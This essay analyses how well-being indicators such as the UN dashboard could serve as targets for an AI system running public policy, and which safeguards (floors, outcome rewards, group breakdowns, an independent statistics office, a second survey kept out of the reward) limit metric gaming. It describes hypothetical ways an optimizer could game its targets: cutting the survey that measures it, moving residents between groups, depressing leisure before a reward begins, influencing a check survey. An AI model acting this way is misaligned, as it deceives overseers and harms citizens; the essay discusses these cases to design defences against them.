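Measuring a problem does not by itself bring action. In the 1970s researchers developed scientific measures of noise and linked noise to stress, but governments did little about it. American water pollution laws of the same period owed more to photographs of dead fish than to measurements of water quality. Cobb and Rixford add that indicators are more likely to lead to change when their publishers control the resources. Santa Monica, California, found that only 15% of its city vehicles ran on cleaner fuels. It owned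 the vehicles, so it was able to plan to raise the share to 75%.

They also warn that seeking consensus produces indicators that challenge nobody. A program at the University of Pittsburgh could report frankly on the gap between Black and white residents because building consensus was not its main concern. By contrast, many of the people the UN group consulted advised against politically sensitive indicators, and any resolution will need broad support among governments.

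Cobb and Rixford chose their cases to illustrate the lessons, so the cases show what can go wrong but not how often. Their central complaint was that nobody acted on the numbers. An AI system with an indicator as its target would solve that problem, but it would also make misleading indicators more harmful, since they do little damage when nobody acts on them.

### Several indicators instead of one

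A dashboard can reveal a loss that a single target would hide. If a plan raises household income but makes more people lonely, the dashboard shows both changes. This protection covers only what the dashboard measures, and the UN dashboard has no indicator of leisure. If people worked longer weeks, it would show their higher income directly but their lost leisure only indirectly, for instance in life satisfaction.

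A dashboard offers this protection but does not set priorities among its indicators. A designer could try to avoid the problem by accepting only plans that make no indicator worse. But if a plan has a 90% chance of leaving any one indicator unharmed, and the chances are independent, it has only a 4% chance of leaving all 31 unharmed (0.9³¹ ≈ 0.04). With Oregon's 272 indicators, practically no plan would pass.

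A ministry with a dozen plans would probably find that none passed all 31 checks. An AI system with a million would have about 38,000 left and would need some other basis for choosing among them. If it chose the plan with the most growth, it would favor plans that achieved growth by worsening something the dashboard omits. The rule therefore protects the listed indicators better than a single target does, but the more plans a system searches, the more of the damage shifts to things that aren't listed.

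If the system may accept losses in some indicators, it needs a way to weigh them against gains in others. Even putting all 31 on a common scale and adding them up assigns weights. Life satisfaction would count for 1/31 of the total, the same as living near an all-season road, and current well-being would count for nearly half because the group happened to choose 14 indicators for it. For some indicators, it is also unclear whether a rise or a fall is an improvement. Less time spent on unpaid care could mean that nurseries have opened or that nobody is looking after the old.

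The system could instead infer the trade-offs from past budgets. A government that has neglected its prisons for thirty years would then appear to place little value on prisoners, and the system would continue the neglect.

### The case against a master number

Alexandrova argues that no single number can replace a political decision, and that each new index is better than the last in one respect and worse in another, since a broader index needs data that are harder to collect and a simpler one leaves more out. Supporters of the Wellby admit that it involves compromises. Alexandrova asks why people should not settle these through open political debate about which of several indicators best matches their priorities at the time. Alexandrova adds that many people reject the idea that policy should maximize how good people feel, because they care more about rights and opportunities.

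Supporters of a combined measure reply that imperfect evidence is better than none and that the Wellby need not be the only basis for a decision. Another reply is that people still make trade-offs when they refuse to state them. Suppose a transport department pays for road crossings that save one life for every $6 million, while a health department turns down a treatment that would save one for every $1 million. The two departments are then valuing road users' lives more than six times as highly as patients' lives, although nobody voted for this. Moving $6 million from crossings to the treatment would save five more people. The UN group similarly writes that building an index forces explicit choices about weights.

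This reply is strongest when both options involve the same good, as they do here. Publishing the cost per life saved would expose the inconsistency without a single overall measure. The reply is weaker in Alexandrova's town library example, where residents must weigh being better informed against their mental health, and may reasonably want to decide differently next year.

An AI system that makes a thousand decisions a day can't wait for a debate about each. A town council could approve trade-offs for certain kinds of decisions for a limited time, and have the system refer everything else back. The council would also need to limit the size of each trade-off. A council that accepts ambulances arriving one minute later to save $200,000 has not agreed to a delay of thirty minutes to save $6 million, but a system given only the rate would treat the two as equally good.

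The system could also give the council a list of options to choose from. This keeps the final decision political, but councillors can read perhaps five plans out of a million. The rule for selecting those five already contains trade-offs, so the council would have to approve that rule too.

### Floors instead of sums

When a target adds several goods together, a large enough gain in one can offset any loss in another. The UN group worries about what it calls a "sustainability mirage", in which growing wealth hides the destruction of nature. It therefore includes indicators of planetary boundaries, the environmental limits beyond which the risk of irreparable damage is high. A floor in an AI target applies the same idea, because no amount of income can justify going below it.

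The wording of a floor determines what it protects. Bhutan's Gross National Happiness index, as Corlet Walker and Jackson describe it, counts people as happy if they reach a sufficient level in six of nine areas of life. Someone who reaches that level in all nine could fall below it in three, perhaps including health, and still count as happy. An optimizer could therefore take resources from millions of people without lowering the number counted as happy. A separate floor for each area would prevent that.

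Floors also need a margin for error. Suppose average life satisfaction must stay at 6.0 or above, and the survey has a standard error of 0.1. If the system aims for a survey average of exactly 6.0, the true average will be below the floor about half the time. Requiring a survey average of 6.2 reduces this to about one time in 40. A system that compares many plans needs a wider margin, because it also tends to choose plans whose errors are favorable.

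A recession or an epidemic can put several floors out of reach at once. A ministry would improvise, but a system whose instructions rule out every available plan has no guidance on which floor to restore first. The designers therefore still need to rank the floors, though only for emergencies. Floors are harder than sums for a strong optimizer to exploit, provided that the measurements are reported honestly and the list of goods is right, but they don't stop the system from taking everything above the floor.

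### Outcomes instead of inputs

Rewarding a system for outcomes stops it from accumulating means that don't achieve them. Cobb and Rixford report that community members in Honolulu wondered whether a bigger tourism industry would create more jobs, and found that it did not necessarily do so. A system rewarded for the number of tourists would have kept attracting them anyway. Santa Monica's target of running 75% of its vehicles on cleaner fuels shows how easy it can be to meet a goal for inputs. With 200 vehicles, 30 of them on cleaner fuels, the city could meet the target by scrapping 160 of the others, but it would then be unable to collect most of its garbage.

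Designers can follow Cobb and Rixford's advice to choose indicators that reveal causes and still reward only outcomes, if they use the causal indicators only for planning. For example, a health system has to account for dirty water as a cause of disease, but it should earn no reward for laying pipes that nobody can use.

The main drawback of rewarding an AI system for outcomes is delay. The UN group reports average delays of two to four years for several of its indicators, and its figures on partner violence cover only 2018. Outcomes also depend on much that the system doesn't control, so it could earn the same reward for a good harvest as for a good policy.

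A stronger optimizer creates a different problem, because a reward for outcomes leaves the choice of means open. A system rewarded for fewer homicides and for people feeling safe after dark might propose locking up thousands of young men without trial, which could improve both indicators. The UN group's view that some abuses don't belong in a metric suggests prohibiting certain actions whatever they would achieve. Laws and constitutional rights already place such prohibitions on ministries. A system that searches widely needs them too, but they may not be enough, since it can look for an action that has the same effect as a prohibited one but that no rule mentions.

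### Figures broken down by group

The UN group wants countries to publish figures by region, age, sex, income, ethnicity, disability and several other characteristics. If an AI system must improve the figures for every group, it cannot just raise the overall average by helping only the people who are cheapest to help.

However, figures for small groups are unreliable. Dividing a country by sex, five age bands, ten regions and disability gives 200 groups. A survey of 10,000 people would reach about 50 in each, and if individual answers on life satisfaction have a standard deviation of 2 points, each group's average would have a standard error of 0.28. If each group had a one in 20 chance of appearing to get worse when nothing had changed, there would be about ten false alarms each year. Larger surveys would help, but they cost more and intrude on more people.

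An optimizer could also raise group averages by moving people between groups. Suppose three residents of one district rate their lives at 5, 6 and 7, and two residents of a poorer district rate theirs at 3 and 4. If the person at 5 moves to the poorer district and still answers 5, the average rises from 6 to 6.5 in the first district and from 3.5 to 4 in the second, although nobody is more satisfied.

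A ministry would be unlikely to plan this, but a system that allocated public housing could find thousands of such moves. Following the same people over time and counting each in the group where they started removes the gain. Adding this to the rule gives a strong optimizer fewer ways to sacrifice people unnoticed, but the optimizer can still neglect anyone the surveys miss, such as people in prison or without a home.

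### An independent measuring body

Governments have sometimes pressured their statisticians, and an AI system with influence over its own measurements would have the same opportunity. The UN group asks universities and civil society to publish their own analyses of subjects such as human rights and inequality, where governments may have a conflict of interest. It also asks governments to give statistical offices adequate resources.

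Making the statistical office legally independent of ministers addresses only part of the risk to an AI target. If the AI system draws up the national budget, it also sets the office's budget, and it might cut a survey as the easiest way to avoid bad news. Parliament would have to fund the office separately. The UN group also recommends AI-assisted data processing to fill gaps in the figures. That could be useful, but if the office used a copy of the model that ran the policy, the two might share the same errors even if no official interfered.

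Making the statistics office independent costs money and gives unelected experts some power over what the AI system does. Independence still protects the measurement from an optimizer stronger than a ministry if the system can't influence the office's funding, staff, software or choice of whom to survey. Even then, an accurate measurement doesn't protect what the indicator is supposed to represent. For example, an independent office will accurately record high test scores in a school that has stopped teaching music.

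### Scheduled revision

The theoretical reason for revising a target regularly is that it can become a worse guide as the AI system changes the world. The UN group proposes a permanent group of experts to review its dashboard, partly because AI may change what matters to people. According to the United Nations, Britain revised its well-being indicators after the COVID-19 pandemic to put more emphasis on inequality, including the gender pay gap and unpaid care.

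Each revision makes it harder to compare the new figures with the old ones, and gives interest groups another chance to lobby. If revisions follow a fixed calendar, a system that plans ahead can also exploit them. Suppose people have 30 hours of leisure a week, and officials announce that from January the system will earn a reward for any increase. The system could push leisure down to 25 hours in December, then collect a reward for restoring it to 30. Officials can prevent this by measuring improvement from a date before the announcement.

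The right interval between reviews depends on how fast the system acts. George Gray Molina of the UN Development Programme pointed out at a meeting in July that safety and happiness can shift from day to day, while the climate changes over decades. A yearly review might suit a ministry, but a powerful system could do great harm within a year. It would be safer to hold a review whenever any important indicator has moved by a set amount, and to pause the system until the review is over. This would slow down good policies as well as bad ones, and it would not address harm that no indicator has yet recorded.

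### A second instrument kept out of the reward

American crime statistics show how a second measurement can catch what the first one misses. Until the 1970s the only national source was the FBI's Uniform Crime Reports, which add up what local police forces record. Many victims of rape never go to the police. Cobb and Rixford explain that theft is more likely to appear in the records because insurers require a police report, so wider insurance coverage alone can raise the number of recorded thefts. The National Crime Victimization Survey asks people directly whether they have been victims of a crime. It picks up unreported crimes, but people forget some of what happened over the previous six months.

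The table gives an invented example for a city with 1,000 burglaries, in which people answering the survey forget one burglary in ten.

| What happens | Burglaries | Share reported to police | Police record | Survey estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 900 |
| More households buy insurance | 1,000 | 60% | 600 | 900 |
| Police make reporting more difficult | 1,000 | 40% | 400 | 900 |
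| Burglary falls by a fifth | 800 | 50% | 400 | 720 |

If three-hour waits at the police station deterred people from reporting 200 burglaries, a system rewarded for fewer recorded crimes would gain as much as if it had prevented those burglaries. The survey distinguishes the two cases. Cobb and Rixford conclude that neither the survey nor the police record gives the true amount of crime, and that neither should serve as the standard. An inaccurate survey can still be used to check an AI system, as long as its errors have different causes from those in the police record and the system can't affect the survey's errors.

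Two instruments cost more than one, and a disagreement between them shows only that something needs investigating. In the second row of the table, for instance, insurance causes the disagreement, and the police have done nothing wrong.

Averaging the two sources would destroy the check, even if it gave a better measure of crime, because the system would then be rewarded for influencing both. A strong optimizer might also learn to influence the survey without being rewarded for it, if its operators kept replacing it until the survey looked good. If each harmful version of the system has a 5% chance of passing the check by luck, and the operators try 20 of them, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

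The survey therefore works best when the operators use it seldom and investigate each failure before they build another version. They could also commission a new survey for each check, with different questions and different people, and give no details to the system or to those who train it. This would remove the repeated feedback that could teach a system to pass the check, though it would not make the check permanent.
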